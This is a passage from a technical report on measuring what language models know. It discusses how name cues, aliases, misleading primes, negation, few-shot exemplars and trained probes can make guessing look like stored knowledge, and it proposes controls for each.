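6. counts how many of the wrong answers in the conflicting group are the ones the names suggested.

LAMA-UHN can't stand in for the conflicting group, because many of the names it keeps don't mislead but merely reveal nothing.

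Accuracy will usually be lower on the conflicting facts, but guessing may not explain the whole gap. People with misleading names may also be rarer in the training text. If a model had learned 60% of the consistent facts and 30% of the conflicting ones, the gap would be 30 points even if it never guessed. The model could also have learned more of the conflicting facts, since a biography is more likely to mention someone's native language when readers wouldn't assume it. One check is to ask about the same people's occupations, which names reveal much less often. If accuracy is lower for the conflicting group there too, the model has probably learned less about those people in general.

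Mistakes in the answer key also add to the gap. For example, a set of 1,000 facts might have 950 whose names suggest the true answer and 50 whose names mislead. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, about 19 of the 950 will look cue-conflicting. The conflicting group will then have about 69 facts, about 20 of them with a wrong answer in the key. A model that always gave the true answer would score only 71% on this group, so it is worth checking by hand.

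The sixth step helps here because rarity and bad answer keys don't by themselves make a model give the answer the name suggests. If most errors match the name, the model is probably following it. Even then, the model may have stored the right answer, and the name may be overriding it.

### The same person under another name

Instead of comparing different people, a tester can change one thing in the question and see what happens to the answer.

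| Change to the question | Model that knows the facts | Model that guesses from names |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different name | Answer stays the same | Answer follows the new name |
| Different person, same kind of name | Answer changes to fit the new person | Answer stays the same |

Christopher Columbus, for example, was born in Genoa. His Italian name, Cristoforo Colombo, suggests the right country, but his Spanish name, Cristóbal Colón, suggests Spain. Asking where he was born under each name tests the same fact with a helpful cue and a misleading one. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on whether the model knows more about people whose names match their birthplace than about people whose names don't.

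Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested on a large scale how models respond when the subject of a question goes by a different name. They took the names from Wikipedia redirects, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. Their test set, RedirectQA, has 14,672 facts from 16 relations and 15,888 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair are about the same fact, but one uses the title of the subject's Wikipedia article and the other uses a redirect. They tested 13 models, from a Pythia model with 410 million parameters to GPT-4o-mini, and checked whether each was right under both names, one or neither.

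All the models sometimes switched between right and wrong answers when only the name changed. They were most consistent when the change involved only accents, punctuation or capital letters, and least consistent with alternative names and abbreviations. Initials such as "NYT" caused particular trouble. Larger models within a family were usually more consistent.

A pilot study tested Pythia-12B on 14,489 pairs built from PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity. In 23.7% of the pairs, the model was right under one name and wrong under the other. Of the 7,106 pairs it got right under the usual name, it got 2,821 (40%) wrong under the other name. Of the 7,383 it got wrong under the usual name, it got only 608 (8%) right under the other.

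Some of those 2,821 right answers may have been guesses from the name, but the model could also have stored a fact about David Guetta without having learned that he records as Jack Back. Pythia-12B correctly gave Guetta's occupation as DJ but gave Jack Back's as actor. Nishida and colleagues tested whether the model recognized aliases by asking it if two names belonged to the same subject. It answered yes for only 33% of the true pairs and correctly rejected 71% of the false ones, for an average of 52%, where chance is 50%. Because the model recognized aliases so poorly, a wrong answer under an alias is weak evidence that the original answer was a guess.

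An answer that stays the same under an alias can also be weak evidence of knowledge. Pythia-12B gave Cape Town as the birthplace of both "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee", but a model that guessed from the surname would do the same. Aliases are most informative when the model recognises them and they carry a different cue. The content of the new answer matters as much as its correctness. If a model changes Columbus's birthplace to Seville when the question calls him Cristóbal Colón, it is probably following the name. If it answers that it can't identify him, the alias may be unfamiliar to it.

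Word counts in the training text provide some evidence that models combine information about a subject across its names. Nishida and colleagues counted how often the text mentioned each subject under any name, and how often under the name used in the question. They correlated each count (on a log scale) with Pythia-12B's accuracy, holding the other count fixed. When the question used an article title, the correlation was 0.15 for the total count and about zero for the particular name. When it used a redirect, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.06. A model that guessed only from the name in the question would have no obvious reason to do better on subjects that the text often mentions under other names. However, the correlations are small, and subjects mentioned often may also have answers that are easier to guess.

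### Another person with the same kind of name

Keeping the type of name and changing the person gives a firmer result, because it limits how well any name guesser can do. Suppose two people have names with the same cues but different native languages, A and B. A model that knows nothing about either answers A with probability m(A) and B with probability m(B), and these can't add up to more than 1. If it guesses independently for each person, the probability that it gets both right is

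m(A) × m(B) ≤ 1/4.

Suppose two people's names give the same cues, but one person speaks French and the other Swedish. A model that guesses from the name and always gives the same answer to the same cues never gets both right. If it instead says "French" 80% of the time and "Swedish" 5% of the time, it has a 4% chance of guessing both correctly, compared with 80% for the French speaker alone. With three people and three different languages, the chance of guessing all three correctly is at most 1/27.

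Scoring questions in pairs, with credit only when both answers are right, keeps the guess rate low even if the tester doesn't know which answer the name suggests. The method depends on the names being well matched. Jean Marais and Jean Sibelius share a first name, but a model could pick up a hint of northern Europe from "Sibelius". Two people with the same full name would match perfectly, but the question would then need a clause to identify the person, and that clause would add its own cues.

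### Putting a wrong answer in the prompt

A tester who can't find enough misleading names can add a misleading word to any question. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) calls this mispriming. Kassner and Schütze took the LAMA questions that BERT-large answered correctly and put a wrong word and a question mark in front of each one. BERT correctly gave Moscow as the birthplace of Anatoly Alexine, but when the prompt began with "Kiev?", it switched to Kiev with near certainty.

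The table shows how much BERT-large lost, as a share of its right answers, on the Wikidata part of LAMA. The example question is where Munich is located.

| Word added | Example | Capital cities | Other many-to-one relations and birthplaces | Many-to-many relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Dinosaurs? | 12.7% | 22.1% | 26.6% |
| Right answer to another question in the relation | Somalia? | 20.6% | 48.3% | 55.3% |
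| Wrong answer that BERT itself ranked highly | Prussia? | 30.1% | 59.9% | 58.7% |
| The same, then 20 short neutral sentences | Prussia? | 28.1% | 41.2% | 43.9% |

Kassner and Schütze took the results as a sign that BERT mostly matches patterns and may not have learned facts at all. The results for capitals offer some support for the idea that fragile answers are guesses. Always giving the most common answer almost never works for capitals, so correct answers there are more likely to be stored facts, and they held up best against the misleading cues. But the capitals of countries also appear very often in text, which would strengthen both stored facts and simple associations between words.

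The general conclusion is too strong. Even "Dinosaurs?" made BERT lose between an eighth and a quarter of its right answers, so part of the drop comes from disturbing the sentence. A word already in a passage is also more likely to occur again, so BERT may have stored the right answer and still favored the misprime. A model that answers correctly despite a misprime hasn't necessarily stored the fact either, since a guess can be just as strong as a memory. The test measures how firmly a model prefers its answer, whether that preference comes from a stored fact or a guess.

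A milder distraction had almost no effect on newer models. In *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026) asked for facts within short scenarios. A prompt might say that someone is travelling to a country on business and has to fill in government forms, then ask for the official language. They tested nine Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on 1,742 facts from nine relations, in five languages. They first gave the traveller invented names that never occurred in several large text collections, then 50 common names from each language.

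The scenes generally lowered accuracy compared with direct questions, especially for native languages, capitals and headquarters. The larger Llama and Gemma models were less affected than the smaller ones. The origin of the name had little effect on accuracy. In English prompts, Llama-8B scored 79.7% with English and Chinese names, 79.3% with Arabic, 79.8% with Japanese and 80.0% with Korean. No model's scores differed by more than 1.1 points across name origins.

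These names belong to a bystander, and the prompt still names the country or other subject that the question is about, so the result is little evidence of whether a model would guess Jean Marais's native language from "Jean". Averages can also hide effects that cancel out. A Japanese name might help when the answer is Japanese and hurt when it isn't, so counting how many wrong answers match the traveller's apparent origin would be more informative. A traveller's name is a much weaker cue than a wrong answer at the start of the prompt, so misprimes might still mislead newer models.

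### Negated questions

Kassner and Schütze also inserted "not" into the questions. BERT-large predicted Moscow as Alexine's birthplace, and predicted Moscow again when asked where he was *not* born. On the Wikidata part of LAMA, its top answer was the same with and without "not" for 23% of the questions about capitals, 45% of the many-to-one questions and 54% of the many-to-many ones.

Current models still make this mistake. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six existing test sets. These included PopQA, and some of the sets ask about images or require reasoning. They looked only at questions a model had answered correctly before the negation was added. Across eight models, 37% to 71% of the answers stayed the same, such as "Madrid" for a city that is not the capital of Spain.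 On PopQA, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer 45% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 34% of the time.

In the six open models, repetition became more common as confidence in the original answer rose, so the repeated answers shouldn't be taken for guesses. Yoon and colleagues traced the reason inside four of these models. Negation weakens the attention heads that retrieve the original answer, while other parts of the network promote a default alternative of the same type, such as "Paris". When support for "Madrid" is strong, the weakening isn't enough to stop the model from repeating it. A model could therefore be more likely to fail the test on a well-stored fact than on a shaky guess.

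Passing a negated probe doesn't show that a model knows the fact either. Almost any city is a correct answer to the negated question about Spain, so a model that didn't know the capital would nearly always pass. Negated probes are useful for testing how models handle "not", but they don't separate knowing from guessing.

### Choosing between two similar scientists

A model that gives the wrong answer on a cue-conflicting fact may lack the fact or fail to use it. To distinguish these cases, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked about the necessary facts separately in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

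Scientist QA draws on 9,090 scientists who have Wikipedia pages and pairs those with the most similar careers. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fits both people, followed by a fact that rules one of them out. In one question, the model must choose whether Albert Einstein or Edward Witten is the theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture, became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The right answer is Witten, although much of the description is associated with Einstein. In separate conversations, the model also answers two yes-or-no questions about whether each man received the prize. The final set has 2,925 such items.

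| Model and setting | Errors on all items | Items with both facts right | Errors on those items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.1% | 97.7% | 2.6% |
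| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.2% |

Between 36% and 80% of each model's errors came on items where the model had both facts right. Trouble with "never" can't be the main reason, because when the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight settings had no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. Gemini's low error rates warrant some caution because it wrote the questions.

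Some of the "known" facts may have been lucky guesses. If a model knows one of the two facts and flips a coin on the other, it will get both right as often as it gets only one. GPT-5.2 on high thinking got exactly one right on 362 items and chose the wrong scientist on 133 of them. If the group with both facts right included another 362 items of this kind, they would account for about 133 of its 159 errors. For Gemini on low thinking, the same calculation accounts for only 16 of 57 errors. The coin-flip assumption can overestimate the effect of guessing, since it predicts more errors than Claude made on high thinking. Models therefore do seem to fail to use facts they know, but the table probably overstates how often this happens. Asking each factual question in several ways would give a better estimate.

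Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to strong associations, like the one between Einstein and the Nobel Prize, that override the decisive fact. But they didn't measure how strongly each scientist is associated with the description, so their results don't show how often models choose the more strongly associated candidate. They measured fame, using Wikipedia page views, page length and links, and fame alone doesn't explain the errors. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of items, and every model did better on those items than on the rest. For example, GPT-5.2 on high thinking made errors on 8.2% of those items and 13.5% of the others.

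All eight settings missed the same ten items, including one where the right answer was Jennifer Doudna and the wrong answer was Frances Arnold. A shared association could explain this agreement, but so could incomplete profiles. If a scientist's profile leaves out a prize or a university, a question writer may mistakenly use that scientist as the wrong answer, and models that have learned the missing fact will choose that scientist and be marked wrong.

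With only two options, guessing succeeds half the time, so a right choice on a single item is weak evidence that the model has stored the facts. DeepSeek without reasoning missed at least one of the two facts on 38% of the items it got right. A wrong choice is also weak evidence that the facts are missing, since the model may have stored both and failed to apply them. A low score on ordinary cue-conflicting questions can therefore reflect stored facts that the model didn't use because it followed the cue, as well as facts it never learned.

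## When the examples in a few-shot prompt supply the answer

A misleading word in front of a question can pull a model's answer towards it, and so can the answers in exemplars, the solved examples that testers often put before a question. Exemplars usually raise the score. The tester then has to work out how much of the gain comes from facts the model had stored, because exemplars can supply several things:

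- **The format.** LAMA's template for religion ends with the word "religion", which invites "Christian", but the gold answer is "Christianity". An exemplar shows which form to use.
- **The type of answer.** "Neuer plays for" could end with Germany or Bayern Munich. After "Ronaldo plays for Portugal", it should end with a country.
- **The relative frequency of answers.** Ten random exemplars from LAMA's native-language facts will include about six French speakers.
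- **The gold answer itself.**

Examples that show the answer's format and type help a model express a stored fact, but they also make a guess more likely to succeed. Examples that reveal answer frequencies or gold answers only help the model guess.

The examples about religion and football come from Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021), in *How to Query Language Models?*, who proposed exemplars as a way to make questions clearer. They asked BERT-large what Rodmarton, an English village, is:

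| Text before "Rodmarton is a" | BERT-large's top two answers |
|---|---|
| None | farmer (3.9%), businessman (2.5%) |
| An exemplar about an airport | town (16.9%), village (14.7%) |
| "Nantmor is a village." | village (75.5%), hamlet (16.0%) |

The Nantmor exemplar contains the gold answer. The airport exemplar doesn't, but it still shifted BERT's predictions from people to places. The researchers took this as proof that BERT knows what kind of thing Rodmarton is, though the name also sounds like an English town or village.

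When the prompt included ten examples about similar subjects, BERT-large's score on the Wikidata part of LAMA rose from 32.5% to 44.8%. Adolphs and colleagues concluded that language models contain more knowledge than researchers had assumed. But similar subjects often have the same answer, so choosing them makes it more likely that an example supplies the answer. On Google-RE, the part of LAMA about births and deaths, the score fell from 10.5% to 7.0%. Adolphs and colleagues suspect that BERT had been guessing places of birth and death from people's names, and that the examples interfered with its guesses.

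### The rank of the gold answer within its type

For each LAMA question, Cao and colleagues prompted BERT-large with ten random exemplars from the same relation, none of which had the gold answer. Accuracy rose from 30.36% to 36.23%. The exemplars turned 11.81% of the questions from wrong to right and 5.94% from right to wrong.

To find out what had improved, they measured the gold answer's in-type rank, its position among candidates of the same type. They defined the type of a relation's answers as the narrowest Wikidata category, such as "city", that covers more than 80% of them.

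Suppose BERT ranks Denmark 40th for a Danish person's citizenship, below 37 words that aren't countries and two that are. Denmark's in-type rank, which counts only countries, is 3. If exemplars push every word that isn't a country to the bottom, Denmark will rise to third overall, but its in-type rank will still be 3 because BERT is no better at choosing between countries. Only a better in-type rank would show that the exemplars had helped with that choice.

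The correct answer's in-type rank improved for 33.05% of the questions, stayed the same for 35.47% and worsened for 31.47%. The mean reciprocal rank within types, which scores an answer 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, barely changed, from 0.491 to 0.494. So the examples often changed how BERT ranked the correct country or city against others of its type, but they worsened the ranking almost as often as they improved it.

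The results for single relations show how a better type turns into a higher score:

| Relation | Change in answers of the right type | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | +84.2 points | +43.4 points |
| Employer | +99.2 | +12.0 |
| Where an organisation began | +66.3 | +5.0 |
| Native language | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Administrative region | +11.7 | −12.9 |
| Member of | +16.5 | −14.7 |

BERT scored 0% on citizenship without exemplars, and every question it got right with them had previously drawn an answer of the wrong type. For most of these questions, BERT had presumably already ranked the right country first among countries, either because it had stored the person's citizenship or because the name suggested it. In-type rank can't be used to distinguish stored knowledge from a guess based on the name. It shows only whether exemplars improved the choice among answers of the right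 type.

Nearly all the answers about employers became businesses, but accuracy rose by only 12 points, since there are many businesses to choose from. The examples hardly changed the type of answer about native language, and accuracy there stayed almost the same.

Five of the 41 relations (named after, citizenship, position held, religion and work location) contributed 5.1 points of the 5.9-point average gain, and accuracy fell on 16 others. Cao and colleagues noticed that in a few relations, the examples also showed BERT that the answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Apple Watch". A model that learns this from the prompt gets more questions right without recalling anything about the subject.

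Excluding the gold answer from the exemplars makes the in-type result harder to interpret. On native language, prompts about French speakers never included a French exemplar, while prompts about Danish speakers included about six. A model that copied the most common exemplar answer would therefore always be wrong. If BERT copied at all, this would have pushed gold answers down and could have hidden some real help in choosing among answers of the right type. The exemplars gave almost no net help with this choice, but the experiment penalised copying.

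### How often a model copies an exemplar

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, measured copying in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, without excluding gold answers. They gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version four exemplars before each LAMA question. It repeated one of the exemplar answers in 50.2% of its predictions, although the gold answer was among them for only 24.7% of the questions. Therefore, at least a quarter of its predictions were wrong answers that appeared in the prompt.

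"Calibrate Before Use" (Zhao et al., 2021) describes three biases. Majority-label bias is a preference for answers that occur often in the prompt, and recency bias is a preference for those near its end. Common-token bias is a preference for words that are common in the training text, such as "America" when the correct answer is a rarer name. On LAMA, the model gave the answers of the first two exemplars about 8 percentage points too often, the third's 14 points too often, and the fourth's 16 points too often. Order mattered even more when the model classified film reviews as positive or negative. With the same four exemplars in different orders, accuracy ranged from 54%, close to chance, to 93%.

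Copying can score well if the exemplars come from the same skewed set of facts as the questions. In the earlier example, 60% of the answers are French and ten other languages share the rest equally. Copying the answer of one random exemplar scores 37.6%, the same as guessing each language in proportion to how common it is. If a model instead copies the most common answer among ten random exemplars, it will answer French in about 98% of prompts and score about 59%. Exemplars can therefore bring a model close to the 60% majority baseline even if it had no information beforehand about which answers were common.

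### Correcting for the pull of the exemplars

To correct for these biases, Zhao and colleagues proposed contextual calibration. The tester keeps the exemplars and replaces the question's input with something that has no content, such as "N/A". On LAMA, the last line might become "N/A was born in". The model's response shows which answers the prompt favours. The corrected score for answer o is

P(o | exemplars, real question) / P(o | exemplars, content-free question),

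and the tester picks the answer with the highest score.

In one case, after a prompt with one negative and one positive film review as examples, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Ideally, this would have been 50%. If the model then gives a real review a 58% probability of being positive, dividing each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" gives corrected scores of 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the answer changes from "positive" to "negative".

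This is the same division as with subject-free questions, but the examples stay in the prompt, so it also corrects for their influence. The researchers averaged the probabilities from three content-free inputs. They report that subtracting the content-free probabilities worked better than dividing by them when the model could choose from a large vocabulary.

Their results on LAMA, for two sizes of GPT-3, were:

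| Exemplars | 2.7 billion parameters, before | After | 175 billion parameters, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0% | 22.7% | 23.5% | 30.1% |
| 1 | 29.7% | 31.6% | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| 4 | 35.8% | 37.4% | 62.0% | 61.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% | 42.5% | 63.8% | 63.6% |

The correction helped most without exemplars and made almost no difference with eight. The eight exemplars may still have influenced the answers. As with the similar correction to BERT, the model may have lost lucky guesses on LAMA while recovering some stored facts. Testing on a balanced set such as WIKI-UNI would show whether this happened.

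The table also suggests that copying can't explain all of the gain from exemplars. With four random exemplars, the prompt contains the gold answer for about a quarter of the questions. Even if the largest model got all of those right by copying, it must have answered about another 37% of the questions correctly without seeing the answer. That is more than the 23.5% it scored with no exemplars, or the 30.1% with the correction. Some of these answers could still be guesses from names.

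Replacing the real input with "N/A" isn't always a good way to estimate a model's bias. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey of methods, reports that later researchers used random words from the task's own text instead, and found that both methods can fail when they estimate the bias badly. For factual questions, contextual calibration also doesn't correct for hints in the subject's name, and neither does any other correction calculated without the subject.

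### Wrong answers in the exemplars

If exemplars mainly supply the format and the type of answer, it shouldn't matter much whether their answers are correct. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with models up to the size of GPT-3 and usually 16 exemplars per prompt. Replacing the exemplars' answers with random ones from the same set of options generally lowered scores by no more than five points, with an average loss of 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Replacing them with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted an answer directly from the question. Showing the models the possible answers therefore helped more than matching those answers correctly to the inputs.

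Min and colleagues didn't test open-ended questions, but guessed that correct answers might not be necessary there either. One reason to doubt this is that 16 random answers will usually show a model every option in a task with only two or three, but only a few of the many options in a LAMA relation.

Khan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, asked Llama-2-7B for the birth year of the physicist Peter Grünberg, who was born in 1939. When the prompt used the words "was born in" and gave two exemplars, the model answered 1939 whether the exemplars had the right years, the wrong years or made-up people. When the prompt listed only names and years, the model still answered 1939 after four correct pairs, but it answered 2007 when three of the four years were wrong and 2022 when the people were made up.

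Wrong examples seem to do little harm when the wording already makes the question clear. If the examples are the only sign of what the tester is asking, mistakes in them can obscure the question. A test on a single physicist can't establish this, but a larger test by Khan and colleagues also found that errors matter in bare lists. They gave Mistral-7B, an open model, a list of 200 Nobel laureates and their birth years. Changing 40 of the years to wrong ones clearly lowered the probability of the right years nearby, while replacing 40 laureates with invented people barely lowered it.

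### Fifty exemplars and no written question

Khan and colleagues turned such lists into a way of estimating what a model knows. The prompt lists 50 subject-object pairs from one relation, followed by the subject in question, as in "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". The model must infer the relation and supply the missing object. The tester compares the probability of the gold answer with those of 99 wrong answers from the same relation, so a random choice is right 1% of the time.

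They designed the method to avoid cues in the wording. For example, the template "x is elected y" for the relation "position held" rules out professors and favours presidents. The method also needs no separate template for each relation or model. They used it to compare 49 open models on 20,000 facts from 50 relations.

Across 12 relations and four models, the exemplars scored 61% and hand-written templates scored 45% when the models wrote their own answers. When the models chose among 100 answers of the right type, the scores were 78% and 71%. The gap shrank from 16 points to seven, so much of the exemplars' original advantage probably came from showing the models the format and type of the answer, as with BERT.

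The other seven points could come from a clearer idea of the relation, from the frequencies of the answers, or from the gold answer appearing among the exemplars. Replacing the template with a list of exemplars removes the cues in the template's wording but adds others. Fifty random exemplars reveal a lot about how often each answer occurs, and an answer that accounts for 5% of a relation's facts will appear at least once in 92% of such prompts unless the tester removes it.

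A guess rate of 1% is therefore too low. A Pythia model with only 70 million parameters scored 33.4% on this test. With g = 0.01, the guessing formula would imply that the model knew about a third of the facts, which is hard to believe for such a small model. The method is safer for birth years, because a person's name gives little clue to the year and no single year is very common. Mistral-7B assigned an average probability of about 0.85 to the correct years in the list of laureates, which is strong evidence that it had stored many of them.

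Khan and colleagues also report that models trained to follow instructions nearly always scored lower than their base models. They take this as a sign that the extra training reduced how much knowledge can be extracted from the models. But the training may also have made the models worse at continuing a bare list, in which case they could still have the facts.

### Newer models

Newer work suggests that copying is still common but not universal. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on prompts where a nearby example suggested one answer and the rule behind the examples gave another. About a third of the models preferred the copied answer. Most of the others followed the rule and tended to be more accurate.

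A list of exemplars can also fit more than one relation. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a prompt that pairs Einstein with Germany and Newton with England, then ends with Marie Curie. The paper gives "Polish" as the answer if the relation is nationality. But someone who took the relation to be the country where each scientist did their best-known work might say France. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), exemplars that made the relation clear led to higher accuracy than ambiguous ones on two tasks, matching countries with sports and companies with people. The gap generally grew with more exemplars. So exemplars can raise accuracy by clarifying the question as well as by leaking the answer.

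Exemplars can also make a model rely less on what it has learned. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, gave GPT-5.2 sixty kinds of calculation, such as predicting when a cooling object will reach a certain temperature. They posed the problems with no exemplars, then with ten correct ones that showed inputs and results but no working. With exemplars, the share of solutions that relied on a recalled formula fell by 6 to 20 percentage points in all five scientific fields, as the model more often estimated the result from the numbers in the prompt.

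Accuracy fell by 15.7 points in economics and rose by 13.3 in geoscience. The overall change of −1.4 points hid both effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 also did worse in economics and better in geoscience. Facts about people may behave differently, since you can't estimate someone's birthplace by interpolating between two others. But the study shows that even correct examples can raise a score while the model recalls less.

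The choice of exemplars also affects how well a model answers factual questions. Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023) found in *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge* that exemplars whose answers the model didn't know lowered its scores on questions with several right answers. A mix of known and unknown information worked best. They suggest that unknown exemplars may encourage the model to make up answers instead of retrieving what it has stored. The invented laureates did much less harm, perhaps because the other 160 pairs still made the question clear.

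### Controls on exemplars

Each of these controls removes or measures one of the things that exemplars supply:

1. Ask the questions without exemplars, then again after unrelated text of about the same length. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), truthful answers to other questions made Qwen3 32B more honest, but so did random chat. A gain that also appears with unrelated text doesn't depend on what the exemplars contain.
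2. Remove exemplars that have the gold answer. The model can then no longer get a question right by copying.
3. Draw the exemplar answers evenly from the relation's list of answers, so that the exemplars don't reveal which are common.
4. Shuffle the answers among the exemplars. This keeps the format, type and frequencies but breaks the true pairings. Then replace the answers with others of the same type to remove the original frequencies, and finally with answers of a different type.
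5. Rotate several exemplar sets and orders, and report the spread of scores. It is best to vary one thing at a time. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a study of models that grade answers, used five sets with no exemplars in common and kept the order within each set fixed, to separate the effect of the labels from that of their order.
6. Ask about matched invented subjects after exactly the same exemplars. This gives a guess rate that includes the influence of the whole prompt.

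A model may still know the facts even if it scores lower after the example answers are shuffled or replaced. It may have taken the wrong answers as the pattern to follow.

Removing the gold answer from the examples can lower or raise a model's accuracy. A model that tends to copy will shift towards the wrong answers in the prompt. In a relation with few possible answers, such as continents, a model could work out the answer by noticing which one is missing. One way to check for both effects is to use the same balanced set of examples for every question and report accuracy separately for questions whose gold answer is in the prompt and those whose gold answer isn't. If two balanced sets contain different answers, the tester can swap them and compare accuracy on the same questions with and without the gold answer in the prompt.

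Invented subjects then make it possible to correct the scores. Here is a made-up example, with each exemplar prompt used for both the real subjects and their invented partners:

| Prompt | Accuracy on real subjects | Matches for invented subjects (g) | Estimated share known (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 50% | 20% | 38% |
| Ten random exemplars | 65% | 45% | 36% |
| Ten exemplars without the gold answer | 42% | 5% | 39% |

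The exemplars mostly changed how often the model guessed right, so the corrected estimates are nearly the same. Accuracy alone would suggest that random exemplars uncover many hidden facts and that removing the gold answer makes the model forget some. However, k will fall if the model sometimes copies an answer instead of giving the one it has stored, because k covers only the knowledge that this prompt brought out.

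## Control tasks for trained probes and optimised prompts

Ten or fifty solved examples can show a model which answers are common. Some testers use hundreds or thousands of known facts to train a small classifier on the model's internal states, or to tune a prompt. If 60% of the training facts about native language have the answer "French", training can make the classifier or the prompt favour "French". The tester may then credit the model with knowledge that came from the training facts.

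Researchers call a classifier trained on a model's internal vectors a probe. This report calls it a "trained probe" to distinguish it from a factual probe, which is a question. The tester runs each text through the model, records the vector that one layer produces, and trains the classifier to predict a label from that vector. The model doesn't change. A linear probe scores each label with a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. A larger probe first passes those numbers through one or more hidden layers, so it can learn more complicated rules.

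### A random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a trained probe can learn by itself. They worked on grammar, using ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probes had to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. To build the control task, they:

1. drew a random part of speech for every distinct word in the vocabulary, with common ones more likely;
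2. gave the word that label wherever it appeared, whatever the sentence;
3. trained the same kind of probe on the same vectors to predict these labels;
4. subtracted its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task.

ELMo can't have learned the random labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

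| Trained probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On the real task, the large probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one, but it was far better at memorising. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech in an accessible way. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy on the real task and made memorising much harder. Dropout, the usual method of restraining such probes, mostly did not help.

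The 92.8% shows that the probe could have memorised a label for nearly every word, but not that it did so on the real task, where easier rules were available. It is not a guess rate, so putting it into the guessing formula would be a mistake.

### Random labels for facts

An equivalent control task for facts gives each subject a random answer, with Jean Marais speaking Danish and Daniel Ceccaldi speaking Korean. It can measure memorising only if the same people appear in the training and test questions, perhaps in different wordings. But testers normally keep the two sets of people apart. Hewitt and Liang point out that accuracy on random labels can't exceed the share of test words that appeared in training, plus chance on the rest. This limit is high in a grammar test, where most words have appeared in training, but if every test subject is new, a probe of any size will score at chance.

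Suppose the tester draws the random answers in proportion to the real ones, so that 60% are French. A probe that always predicts "French" will score about 60% on both tasks, and its selectivity will correctly be zero. But a probe that has learned from the training facts that people called Jean speak French might score 80% on the real task and 60% on the control. Its selectivity of 20 points would look like evidence of stored facts, although the probe has only learned to guess languages from names.

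Recent work often uses this weaker kind of control. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 models to assign one of three classes to the "evidence state" of a model that answers from retrieved documents. The probes scored between 69% and 91% with real labels and averaged 33% with shuffled labels. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, gave each question one random letter and tested the probes by cross-validation. These checks can catch a serious error, such as test items leaking into the training set, but they can't rule out a shortcut, because a probe that relied on one would also fall to chance when the labels were random.

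A better control for facts assigns random answers based on something that training and test subjects share, such as a first name. For example, it might assign Danish to every Jean and Korean to every Giovanni. High accuracy would then show that the probe can extract first names from the model's vectors and memorise an answer for each.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses similar controls for positions in a text. Its probes predict success or failure from a model's internal states, but they could do this just by detecting which position a state came from. One control gives every position a fixed random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states from the same position, so each position keeps its success rate.

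The second control would suit facts well. Suppose ten people in a test set are called Jean and eight of them speak French. The tester shuffles the ten answers among them, does the same for every other first name in both the training and test sets, and trains a new probe. A probe that uses only first names will predict "French" for every Jean and get eight right before and after the shuffle, but one that uses stored facts should do better with the real answers. The drop in accuracy measures how much the probe gains from information in the vectors beyond the first name, though this could still include the surname.

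### Measuring information or effort instead

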